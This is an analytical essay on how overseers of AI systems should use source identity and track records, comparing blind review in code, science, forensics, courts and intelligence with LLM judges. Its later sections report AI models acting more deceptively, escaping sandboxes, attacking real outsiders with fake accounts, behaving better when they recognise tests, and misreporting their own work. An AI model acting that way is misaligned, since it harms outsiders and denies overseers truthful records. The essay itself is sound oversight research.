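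A reviewer can get much of this context without knowing the author's name. The author can explain the purpose of a change in its description, and the software can display the author's time zone. An AI overseer could likewise receive the task, the deadline and the tools an agent used without being told which model the agent runs on. Reviewers and authors can also exchange questions quickly if the system passes messages under a code name.

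Whether an author has permission to make a change is harder to separate from who the author is. Reviewers could press a button to reveal the author, and 7 of the 53 explanations they gave for doing so were that they needed to know whether the author was allowed to make the change. For example, one author had added themselves to the list of people who control a piece of code. Similarly, when an AI agent asks to change an access list, an overseer needs to know whether that agent has the authority, which is a fact about the source but not about its track record. The system could check the permission itself and give the overseer only the result.

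Reviewers pressed the button to reveal the author's name in fewer than 1% of reviews, yet 52% of reviewers called it essential. They usually knew who the author was already, so they needed the button less than that figure suggests. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend keeping the button, showing the author's time zone, and revealing the name once the reviewer has approved the change. Revealing the name afterwards lets engineers keep up with their colleagues' work, which some missed doing during the study.

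### Telling people how accurate an AI system is

People who supervise AI systems can be given a measured success rate, which peer reviewers lacked. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how such a figure affects laypeople. They varied both the accuracy that participants were told a model had achieved on earlier data and the accuracy participants then observed. They measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy.

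This matters for tasks without an answer key. Someone who approves medical summaries, for example, may never learn which ones were wrong, and so may not notice that a supposedly reliable system keeps failing, as they could if they saw the right answers. An inflated or outdated reliability figure could therefore go uncorrected for a long time.

Trusting an AI system more does not necessarily lead to better decisions. For example, a person might be right about 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and have help from an AI system that is right 76% of the time on both.

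| How the person uses the AI system | Share of questions on which they follow it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 70% |
| Follows it on a random half | 50% | 73% |
| Follows it on a random four-fifths | 80% | 75% |
| Follows it on the hard questions only | 50% | 83% |
| Always follows it | 100% | 76% |

Following the system a random four-fifths of the time instead of a random half is a large increase in trust, but it adds only about 2 percentage points of accuracy. Following it on the right half adds 10 points with no increase in trust. A single accuracy figure for the system can help people choose that half, but only if they also know how likely they are to be right on each question. They should then follow the system whenever their own chance of being right is below 76%.

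Studies that measure only agreement with the system can't detect this difference. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reviews several of them. Higher stated accuracy increased trust in experiments on speed dating and on estimating jail terms, but it had no significant effect on reliance in a loan experiment. One of the speed-dating studies, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), also showed participants the model's confidence in each prediction, and the effect of that confidence depended on the stated accuracy. One suggested reason is that people treat a measured accuracy as a fact and a model's confidence as an estimate.

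There is less evidence about the decisions themselves. Cau and Spano describe a study of deception detection in which telling people that the system was highly accurate improved their performance about as much as explaining its predictions did. That makes sense if the system was much better than the people, because following it more often would then almost always help. In another study, on predicting incomes, people trusted the system more when its confidence scores were higher, but the researchers found no evidence that showing them the scores improved accuracy.

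Cau and Spano also ran their own experiment, in which 288 people each decided on eight loan applications with different kinds of AI assistance. Participants relied significantly more on the system when its confidence was high. Yet they ranked information about the system, including its accuracy and confidence, as less important to their decisions than the loan details or the explanations. People may misjudge how much such figures affect them, which is a reason to measure the effect instead of asking them about it.

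*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes people who followed an AI system too little. Participants knew that the system's historical accuracy was about 76%. They answered each question three times, and were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. If the system performed at its historical rate, participants could have reached about 76% by copying it, so they achieved only a third of the possible gain. The explanations increased their confidence but did not improve their accuracy.

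The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people. The comparison is also between stages, so the improvement shows the value of seeing an answer but doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the 76% figure. That would require a comparison with people who saw the same answers without the figure.

*Misplaced Trust* (2020) observed that no conclusive experiment had shown whether information about a model's performance was useful, or to whom. That still fairly describes the evidence on decisions. Telling people how accurate a system is often changes how much they rely on it, and probably improves their decisions when the system is clearly better than they are and they would otherwise ignore it. The experiments give little reason to think that the accuracy figure alone helps people recognise which outputs are wrong, which is most of an overseer's job. People can also consider a system reliable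 but be unwilling to let it guide their decisions, as *Engaging with AI* (2025) suggests for high-stakes choices.

### Labels that say a machine wrote the text

A label such as "AI-written" contains much less information than an accuracy figure, because it gives only the kind of source. In the checkpoint example, the label would apply to both A and B, so an overseer who saw it would know no more than a blind one. The label could improve decisions only if the pool also contained human work with a different error rate.

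Evidence on how source labels affect people's judgments is mixed. *Label Over Logic?* reports that labels biased people's judgments of fallacies, a task in which no track record could justify a change of verdict. The notes that Xu and colleagues added to answers barely changed people's ratings. Neither result shows that a label made people more accurate. A fair test would give reviewers a mixture of human and AI work with known errors, truthfully label a random half of it, and count the errors they caught and the sound texts they rejected.

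## Institutions that judge blind first and consult the record later

Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommended revealing a code author's name after the reviewer has approved the change. Other institutions already work in a similar order. Forensic examiners can study a trace before they see the suspect's sample, and the panels that review proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope rank them before reading about the teams. American courts keep much of a defendant's past from the jury but let the sentencing judge consider it. Intelligence services instead grade the source and the report separately. These arrangements differ most in how much the later information can change the first judgment.

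### The trace before the suspect

An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint with a suspect's clear one may start to see the suspect's features in the smudge. Sequential unmasking guards against this by requiring the examiner to analyse and document the crime-scene trace before seeing the suspect's sample. Somebody else has to control the information, so the paper *Sequential Unmasking* proposes that in DNA laboratories a case manager decide what to test and how, and that the analyst not learn facts irrelevant to the task.

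Under the original procedure, examiners could change their first analysis freely as long as they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, *linear sequential unmasking*, limits the changes. For example, a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it.

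The most fully developed option restricts revisions according to the examiner's confidence. Examiners state how sure they are of each judgment before they see the suspect's sample. They can then revise a tentative judgment fairly easily, but revising a confident one may require a blind review by a second examiner, or the laboratory may forbid it. If the first analysis contains many tentative judgments, several examiners can assess the trace independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the sample.

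There is little evidence that this reduces errors. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which the examiner who made an erroneous identification had made substantive changes after seeing the reference print. That makes late changes a plausible warning sign, but a single error can't show how many errors the procedure would prevent.

Forensic examiners also need the suspect's sample but see it late because it could bias them, and they should never see irrelevant facts about the case. Dror and colleagues count an examiner's expectation of a particular result, formed from earlier cases, as a biasing influence. A model's error rate creates the same kind of expectation, so a laboratory that followed this reasoning would never show it to an AI judge and would leave it for whoever makes the final decision. A description of the source's usual faults is more like the suspect's sample, because the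 judge can use it to examine the output.

### The proposal before the team

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which manages the review of Hubble proposals, introduced fully anonymous review in 2018. It had found that proposals led by men succeeded 23.5% of the time between 2001 and 2012, compared with 18.6% for those led by women, according to *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz, 2021).

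STScI's *HST Anonymous Proposal Reviews* requires astronomers to describe the science without identifying themselves and to submit a separate statement of the team's expertise. A panel ranks the proposals on their science, while a staff member in the room stops any discussion that turns to the people behind them. Once the ranking is final, the panel reads the expertise statements for the proposals it has recommended. It can then flag a team as clearly unqualified, with a detailed written reason, and STScI's Director decides whether to reject the proposal.

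The expertise statement can therefore only count against a proposal. If the Director rejects one at this stage, no lower-ranked proposal takes its place, which presumably removes any temptation for panellists to use a rival team's weak record to make room for a favourite.

In *HST Cycle 34*, a briefing for reviewers, Jones (2026) adds that panellists get about 20 minutes to read the statements and cannot opt out. Neither inexperience with Hubble data nor a failure to publish results from earlier observations is enough reason to flag a team. In eight years, the check has not removed any proposals, so it has not changed which projects go ahead. It may still deter unqualified teams from applying, or reassure astronomers who feared that anonymity would waste telescope time.

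*Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) analysed 15,545 applications over 16 rounds. The gap between men's and women's success rates fell from about 5 percentage points to about 2 after STScI began hiding names. In the last round before the changes, male reviewers rated women's proposals slightly lower than men's, by 0.09 standard deviations, but they did not do so afterwards.

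This is weaker evidence for full anonymity than it looks, because only one of the five later rounds was fully anonymous. In the other four, STScI had made smaller changes, such as listing investigators alphabetically to make the leader harder to identify. Neill Reid of STScI told Berkowitz that early measures of this kind had changed nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Johnson and Kirk's result.

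Berkowitz reports that in three fully anonymous rounds, the gender gap was about 1 percentage point, and scientists who had never led a successful proposal led 30% of the winning ones, up from about 5%. Donahue, in *Dual Anonymous Proposal Review*, suggests that part of this rise may come from the applicants, because teams no longer have a reason to put a famous member's name first. Comparing the career stages of all applicants before and after the change would help show how much of the rise came from who applied as leader.

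These figures show who wins telescope time, not whether Hubble now does better science. The projects chosen under a fairer distribution could be better, worse or equally good.

Other observatories give the later information more influence. Under LCO's *Anonymization policy*, committee members grade an anonymous part of each proposal. The observatory's Director and Operations Scientist then choose which proposals to accept, and can use the named part to break ties or adjust the cutoff. A good record can therefore help a proposal, but only near the cutoff.

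### The charge before the criminal record

Rule 404(b) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (United States Code, 2023) bars evidence of a person's other crimes or wrongs when it is used to show that the person has a certain character and acted accordingly this time. A prosecutor can't argue that the defendant robbed two banks before and so probably robbed this one. The court may admit the same evidence for another purpose, such as proving motive, knowledge, identity or the absence of a mistake. For example, if the safe was opened in the same unusual way as in the defendant's earlier robberies, those robberies may help to show who opened it. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must give the defence a notice stating the permitted purpose and the reasoning behind it.

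The committee that drafted these rules explained them by quoting the California Law Revision Commission's view that character evidence proves little, may be very prejudicial and distracts from what actually happened. The first claim is doubtful in general. In the earlier burglary example, a past conviction multiplied the odds of guilt by 40. But when police look for suspects among people with records, as they often do, the record has already helped to bring the defendant to court, so the jury learns much less from it than it would about a person chosen at random. Taylor and Yildirim's reasoning about effort suggests a further objection to using records, that people whom juries would convict because of their past have less to gain by staying honest.

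After a conviction, the question changes from what the defendant did to what sentence to impose, and the judge does consider the defendant's criminal history.

The ban is less strict in practice than its wording suggests. *Character Assassination*, an article that proposes amending the ban, notes that courts admit past acts under Rule 404(b) every day and that this rule is the most frequently used and cited rule of evidence. A related rule lets prosecutors use some past convictions to attack the credibility of defendants who testify. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) writes that many courts have misapplied this related rule's test and admitted convictions similar to the crime charged, the kind most likely to make jurors think the defendant did it again. In May 2026 the committee voted 7–2 to recommend a stricter test.

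The ban itself is a poor model for AI oversight, because the purpose of an error rate is to infer present errors from past ones. It is more useful as an example of separating two questions: whether a summary is flawed, and what to do about the checkpoint that wrote it. The answer to the second can properly depend on the checkpoint's whole history. The trouble with the exceptions is that a judge who has seen a record for one purpose can easily use it for another. A developer should therefore withhold whatever the judge doesn't need, rather than rely on an instruction to ignore it.

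### Two grades for one report

Armies have long graded intelligence reports with a letter for the source and a number for the content. Samet (1975) describes the system in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. The letter runs from A for a completely reliable source to E for an unreliable one, and is based mainly on how often the source's earlier reports proved true. The number runs from 1 for information that other sources confirm to 5 for improbable information. F and 6 mean that the rater can't judge. The US Army instructed raters in its manual to assign the two grades independently, so a doubtful report from a normally reliable source could receive a B4.

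Raters seldom gave a source and its report different grades. In an army field exercise that Samet cites, 87% of graded reports had a source letter and a report number that matched, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% had a B2. This doesn't prove that raters let one grade determine the other. If 80% of sources deserved a B and 80% of reports a 2, independent grading would still produce a B2 64% of the time. Reliable sources should also produce more credible reports.

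In his own experiment, Samet asked 37 army captains how likely a report with a given letter was to have a given number, and how likely reports with various grades were to be true. About a quarter treated the letter and number as independent, while the rest expected them to match closely. When estimating whether a report was true, the captains gave much more weight to the number than to the letter.

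If the two grades overlap, a reader who treats them as independent will count the source's record twice. Suppose 80% of a source's reports are true, which gives odds of 4 to 1, and the content of this report triples them to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance that the report is true. If the rater's content grade already includes the source's record, a reader who multiplies by 4 again will get odds of 48 to 1, or 98%.

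More guidance may not solve the problem. In another study that Samet cites, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the official content grade 49% of the time and the official source grade 15% of the time, and a step-by-step decision chart did not help. Samet suggested replacing both grades with one probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including the source's measured reliability. That prevents double counting as long as readers know that the figure already includes the source's record, but they can no longer see how much of it comes from the source. Having one person grade the content before anyone reveals the source would keep the two judgments separate.

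### The case for blinding by default

Ballantyne and Celniker, in *No Peeking*, argue for blind scientific review, in which journals hide any information that is not *task-relevant* unless hiding it has a significant downside. Information is task-relevant if it is good evidence for answering the question the reviewer has been set. What counts as task-relevant can change during a review. A study's results are irrelevant while a reviewer judges its methods, and a reviewer who dislikes the results may find fault with the methods. The results become relevant when the reviewer turns to the conclusions.

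Ballantyne and Celniker see that track records pose a difficulty. If 95% of an author's past papers are good, and a reviewer's judgments are right less often than that, the reviewer would do better to trust the record. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, for example, an unfavourable judgment raises the chance that this author's paper is bad from 5% to only 17%.

They answer that real reviewers can't tell when they are in such a situation. An author's topics, methods and collaborators change from one paper to the next, and standards may slip after a promotion. Failed projects often go unpublished, so the visible record looks too good. They also note that there is no clear evidence that blind reviewers are less accurate. They conclude that reviewers should treat track records as irrelevant in practice, even though a record could be informative in theory.

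These reasons are much weaker for an AI checkpoint. Ballantyne and Celniker contrast research papers with widgets that the same machine makes week after week, and a checkpoint with fixed weights is much more like the machine. A developer can audit a random sample of its outputs, including failures, and measure the error rate for each kind of task. The reasons become stronger again when the tasks change or the developer updates the model under the same name. They are therefore good reasons to hide names and informal reputations by default, but not to ignore a recent audit of the same checkpoint on similar work.

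Ballantyne and Celniker also answer practical objections. Reviewers in small fields may guess who wrote a paper, but hiding authors' identities succeeded 53% to 79% of the time across the disciplines covered by one review. Blind reviewers may miss conflicts of interest or recycled text, but software can look for recycled text before the review, and editors can check for both afterwards. An editor who wants famous authors can use prestige to choose between papers that blind reviewers found equally good. If anonymity makes reviewers careless or cruel, the journal can publish their names afterwards. Ballantyne and Celniker find no evidence that blind review reduces the diversity of authors, and mixed evidence on whether it increases it. Most of these answers rely on revealing the hidden information after the blind stage.

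### A staged procedure for an AI overseer

An AI overseer could work in a similar way. The procedure below is pieced together from these cases and the experiments on LLM judges, and no study discussed here tested it as a whole.

| Step | What happens | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a fresh conversation, the judge reads the output without a name and estimates the chance that it is flawed | Hubble's blind ranking; experiments on models that rate their own actions |
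| 2 | A program saves the estimate, the reasons and the judge's confidence in them | Linear sequential unmasking |
| 3 | The program reveals the source's audited error rate under a stable pseudonym | Hubble's expertise statements; the letter grade in intelligence |
| 4 | The judge may revise the estimate once, with a reason, and the program keeps both versions | Linear sequential unmasking |
| 5 | Only the people who act on the result learn the model's name | STScI's Director and staff |

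For a medical summary, the program might show the judge at step 3 that auditors found serious errors in 18 of 100 summaries by source K7, along with the audit date and the average for all sources. If the judge wants to reverse a verdict it was highly confident in, the program can send the summary to a second blind judge.

The pseudonym links K7's outputs to its record without reminding the judge of anything it has learned about the model's name. The program that holds the key works like a forensic case manager, and it should give each code to one exact version of the weights and issue a new code when the weights change. People who review many of K7's summaries will still form opinions about K7, which can mislead as much as opinions about a name. Changing the codes regularly, while carrying over each source's error rate, would prevent this, but staff with access to the key would then have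 to spot each source's recurring failures because reviewers no longer could. A pseudonym also hides little when there are few sources. If reviewers know that a developer is comparing one good checkpoint with one bad one, they can identify each from its error rate.

The engineers who retrain a checkpoint and whoever decides on its release need to know which checkpoint it is. The Space Telescope Science Institute similarly keeps proposals anonymous to its panels, but not to the Director or the staff who need to know who is on the team.

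Developers should be careful about copying Hubble's rule that the record can only count against a proposal. In the example with checkpoints A and B, the record was useful only because it let the overseer accept A's outputs despite an alarm, so a rule that allowed only downgrades would have made it worthless. Such a rule does protect against a source that builds up a good record and then abuses it, because the record could not reverse the blind judge's rejection of an output.

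### Letting a formula apply the record

Instead of showing the judge an error rate, a program can apply it to the blind estimate:

revised odds = blind odds × (source's usual odds of a flaw / average odds of a flaw across all sources)

In the checkpoint example, this turns a blind estimate of 50% after an alarm into 14% for A and 67% for B, the same figures a judge who knew the source would reach by Bayes' rule. The formula works only if the blind estimates are calibrated to the average error rate and the judge reads every source's outputs equally well.

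Unlike a formula, an LLM judge may overreact to a poor record, or it may barely change its verdict. In the experiment by Tapwal and colleagues, judges that wrote notes first seldom changed their verdicts after learning the true labels.

But a formula can't show the judge which faults to look for, such as a source's habit of omitting unfavourable trials. It is probably best to have the formula apply the error rate and to tell the judge only about the source's usual faults. To revise its estimate, the judge would then have to point to something specific in the summary or the literature. This resembles the forensic rule that examiners may add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It also pushes every revision towards finding more faults, so auditors would need to check how many of the added faults are real.

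In any version, either the judge or the formula should apply the error rate, but not both.

### What the log would measure

A developer could log an LLM judge's blind and revised estimates during ordinary work to test whether true information about a source makes the judge more accurate.

A developer could first use the log to check whether the judge adjusts by the right amount when it learns the source. Suppose it revises an estimate of 50% to 30% if the source is A and to 90% if the source is B, while the formula gives 14% and 67%. On a scale of log odds, where each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the judge moved about half as far as it should have for A and about three times as far as it should have for B. If this pattern recurred, the developer could use the formula, rather than the judge, to account for the error rate.

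Auditors can find out whether the revisions helped by checking only the verdicts that changed, because an unchanged verdict is equally right or wrong at both stages. If 100 verdicts changed between "accept" and "reject", and 60 of the changes were corrections while 40 were new mistakes, the record probably helped. The net gain of 20 is about two standard errors from zero, so the same split among fewer changed verdicts would be weak evidence.

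Judges might also change their verdicts just because they were asked to look again. The program can control for this by having judges take a second look at a random share of outputs without seeing the record. The difference in verdict changes between the two groups is the effect of the record.

The developer should compile each source's track record from audits or blind verdicts, never from verdicts revised after consulting the record. Otherwise, a few unlucky early failures will lead to harsher revisions, which will make the source's record even worse.

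### Where staging breaks down

The first stage is blind only if the judge can't recognise the source. In the experiment with medical questions, models favoured their own answers even without names. When that happens, the log will make the judge look unbiased, because a judge that has already favoured a familiar style has no reason to change its estimate when it learns more about the source. The program can test for this by saving the blind estimate and then asking the judge to guess the source. Ballantyne and Celniker discuss a similar problem in grant applications to the Gates Foundation, where differences in how men and women used language explained a gap in funding. They suggest that journals could start with a bare report of the findings. For an AI-written summary, a program could extract the claims and citations into a standard form for the judge to score first, though it might introduce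 errors.

Agents that work on a task for hours are harder to judge blind. An overseer that follows an agent through hundreds of actions builds up a record of it from the transcript, even if the agent has a pseudonym. A developer could show each action to a judge in a fresh conversation, but some failures are visible only across many actions. For example, an agent that copies a thousand customer files in small batches may be stealing them, even if copying any one file would be routine. The judge needs to see the agent's earlier actions in the task to understand what it is doing now, so judging blind first can at most withhold its record on previous tasks.

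Some decisions can't wait for a second stage. If an agent is about to delete a database, the overseer may have only seconds to stop it. A formula is fast enough, because a program can calculate in advance how strong an alarm from each source must be before the overseer acts on it. Often the record isn't needed. In the checkpoint example, when a missed flaw was ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best rule was to act on every alarm, whatever its source. In such cases the overseer can pause the agent on the blind alarm alone, and whoever decides whether the agent may continue can consult the record.

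## What the records of deployed models show

Voters on Arena, the public ranking of AI models, judge answers without knowing which models wrote them. Most other decisions about deployed models depend on knowing which model did what. A developer can't use verdicts to hold back a faulty model, or to trace a break-in to it, unless someone has linked those verdicts to the model.

### Blind votes on selected entrants

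Hiding names keeps voters from favouring a famous company, but it doesn't control which models enter the ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and could choose to publish only the best result. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which can help a developer train models that Arena's voters like.

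Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. After 1,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would therefore score about 22 points too high on average, enough to make it appear to win 53% of votes against an equally good model.

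Arena's operators replied that any developer is allowed to test several versions, and that the version with the best score may simply be the best. They are partly right, because votes cast after release reduce the effect of luck. Once the chosen version has 10,000 votes, 9,000 of them new, the 22 points gained by luck shrink to about 2. A version that voters really prefer will keep its lead, but they may prefer it for its friendly style. The version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top in April 2025 was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different one.

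Blind voters can't correct for any of this, because they are never told how many versions a developer tried. Arena's staff know the number and could publish it without telling voters which models wrote the answers they are comparing.

### Decisions that need a name

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

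Blind judges could have scored every transcript in such tests, but someone then had to add up the verdicts for each model. The model's full name mattered too, because a ban on everything called GPT-6.1 would have included GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the judges in Popov's filename experiment.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Accounts that left out the model's name would still show how agents misbehave. But to find out whether one model has a recurring fault, an investigator needs to know which model acted in each case and how much work each model did. Suppose one model caused ten of the cases while doing 90% of the work, and another caused nine while doing 10%. For the same amount of work, the second misbehaved about eight times as often.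 The cluster in May and June could come from a faulty model, heavier use or a closer search of those months' logs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

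*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated the incident using simulated versions of the exercise. The failures were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers showed similar results. This comparison required knowing which model produced each transcript, and it affects the remedy. If Mythos 5 were the only model to attack outsiders, withdrawing it might be enough. Because other models do so too, evaluators also need safer exercises, and AISI has stopped enabling internet access as standard.

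An investigation can also find a cause outside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Investigators who sorted the incidents only by model could have missed this common cause and the partner's share of the responsibility.

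The mistake doesn't fully excuse the models. In the AISI investigation, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The four cases also show how hard it is to find every incident in a large set of logs. Anthropic began searching after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported the first three cases, from a search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth case among them in August, seven months after an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access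 and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### How well a record carries over to the next version

A model's behaviour can change greatly between versions. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5, a recent model with a different family name, was therefore a much better guide to Mythos 5.2 than Mythos 5 was.

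To see what the wrong record would do, suppose an overseer watches Mythos 5.2 in scenarios like these, using the automatic check from the checkpoint example. An alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 8, and the overseer should act if the chance of a violation is above 25%. Under Mythos 5's record, an alarm means an 84% chance of a violation. Under Mythos 5.2's own record, it means 20%, so the overseer should let the agent continue. An overseer who relied on the family name would stop the agent after every alarm and be wrong four times out of five. (The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so neither record gives a rate for ordinary work.)

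Weighting the two records equally would give an estimate of 21%, nearly seven times Mythos 5.2's own rate. If the overseer has the same number of tests for each version and counts each old test as a tenth of a new one, the estimate falls to about 6%. Old tests should count for less when the developer has made larger changes between versions, but choosing the discount is guesswork until someone has compared many pairs of versions.

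Some behaviours may also carry over from one model to the next better than others. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes when something useful is outside. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misbehave there far less often than earlier models did. An old record of Claude models would therefore still be useful as a warning that they may leave their sandboxes, but it would greatly overstate how often they misbehave once outside.

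A model's behavior depends on its setup as well as its version. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried measures such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, which reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A 96% reduction would take a model from reaching outside in 25% of cases to 1%, with no change to its weights. A record from one setup can therefore be as misleading about another setup as an old version's record is about a new version.

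Newer versions do not improve in every respect. In its September 2026 account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model was less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

New discoveries can also change the assessment of an existing model. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as very low in June. By September, after the incidents came to light, Anthropic had raised its rating to low.

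Developers nonetheless have some reason to use the records of earlier models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its current models are very unlikely to have a severe, widespread, undetected misalignment. It bases this partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, along with experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, an analysis of the current models' training, and an assessment of those models. Anthropic also lists as a limitation the possibility that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale. An earlier model's record is most useful as a starting estimate, before the new model has its own record.

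### Tests that the model recognises

Even a record for the right version can mislead if the model behaves differently in tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This suspicion may not have changed its behaviour in all of those cases.

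Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for this awareness. A score of 6 or more means the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts and Mythos 5.1 in 35%, but objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

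Mythos 5.2's measured sandbox violation rate was 3.1%, but its rate in scenarios it takes to be real could be much higher. Suppose, as a worst case, that it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so that all its violations came from the scenarios it took to be real. If it recognised 43% of the scenarios, its violation rate in the rest would be 5.4%. If it recognised 96%, the rate would be 78%. These percentages come from different tests, so neither result estimates how the model behaves in real use. But with so many recognised scenarios, the measured rate would hardly limit what the true rate could be.

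peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect more directly. Fable is Anthropic's name for the version of Mythos with stricter safeguards. peralice gave it a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
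|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated about 0.6 times as often as Fable 5.1 without the line, and 0.13 times as often with it. Much of an apparent improvement between versions could therefore come from the newer version responding more strongly to being tested. peralice tried the line on only one task and calls the work tentative.

The same uncertainty affects the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of the test.

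A good record can also make people dismiss real warnings. In a wider benchmark, peralice found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments. When the automatic grader flagged some of its solutions, peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader because of what the model had written about its work. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code in ways that mattered.

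If models behave better when they recognise a test, then misbehaviour in a test is much stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose a harmful model misbehaves half the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, while a harmless model never misbehaves. A single violation would show that a model is harmful. But if the harmful model recognises 96% of tests, it passes any one test 98% of the time, so passing 100 tests reduces the odds that a model is harmful only to about an eighth of what they were. If the harmful model never recognised a test, passing three would reduce the odds by the same amount.

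Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure when a model reasons this way. An overseer could likewise count bad test results fully against a model while giving good results less weight.

Records from ordinary use avoid part of this problem, but their accuracy depends on how well monitors can catch a model's misbehavior. AISI calls this *monitorability* and reports that several of the properties that support it are weakening. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's violations and 40% of another's, and both misbehave equally often, the second will appear to misbehave half as often. Anthropic reported that monitoring had found no cases of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming or acting in an overtly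 malicious way. The value of that finding depends on what share of such cases the monitors would have caught.

### Version identifiers, logs and registries

Product names are a poor way to link a record to a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are two names for one underlying model. One name can also cover several models. Pogorelec reports that when Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic serves an answer from Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. An auditor who counted errors under the name Fable 5.2 could therefore include some that Opus 4.8 made.

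Evaluators add to the confusion when they use different names for the same model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published observations in November on a version of Mythos 5.2 that it had examined in September. METR calls the same version "Model 3 Early" in another report. It explains the connection, but someone compiling records by name could easily count the version as two different models.

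A useful log would therefore contain more than a name:

| What to log | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| An identifier for the exact weights | Keep the records of different versions separate |
| The model that wrote each answer | Find answers from a substitute model |
| The instructions and safeguards in force | Compare models under the same conditions |
| The environment and who built it | Find causes outside the model |
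| All runs, including uneventful ones | Calculate rates instead of counting incidents |

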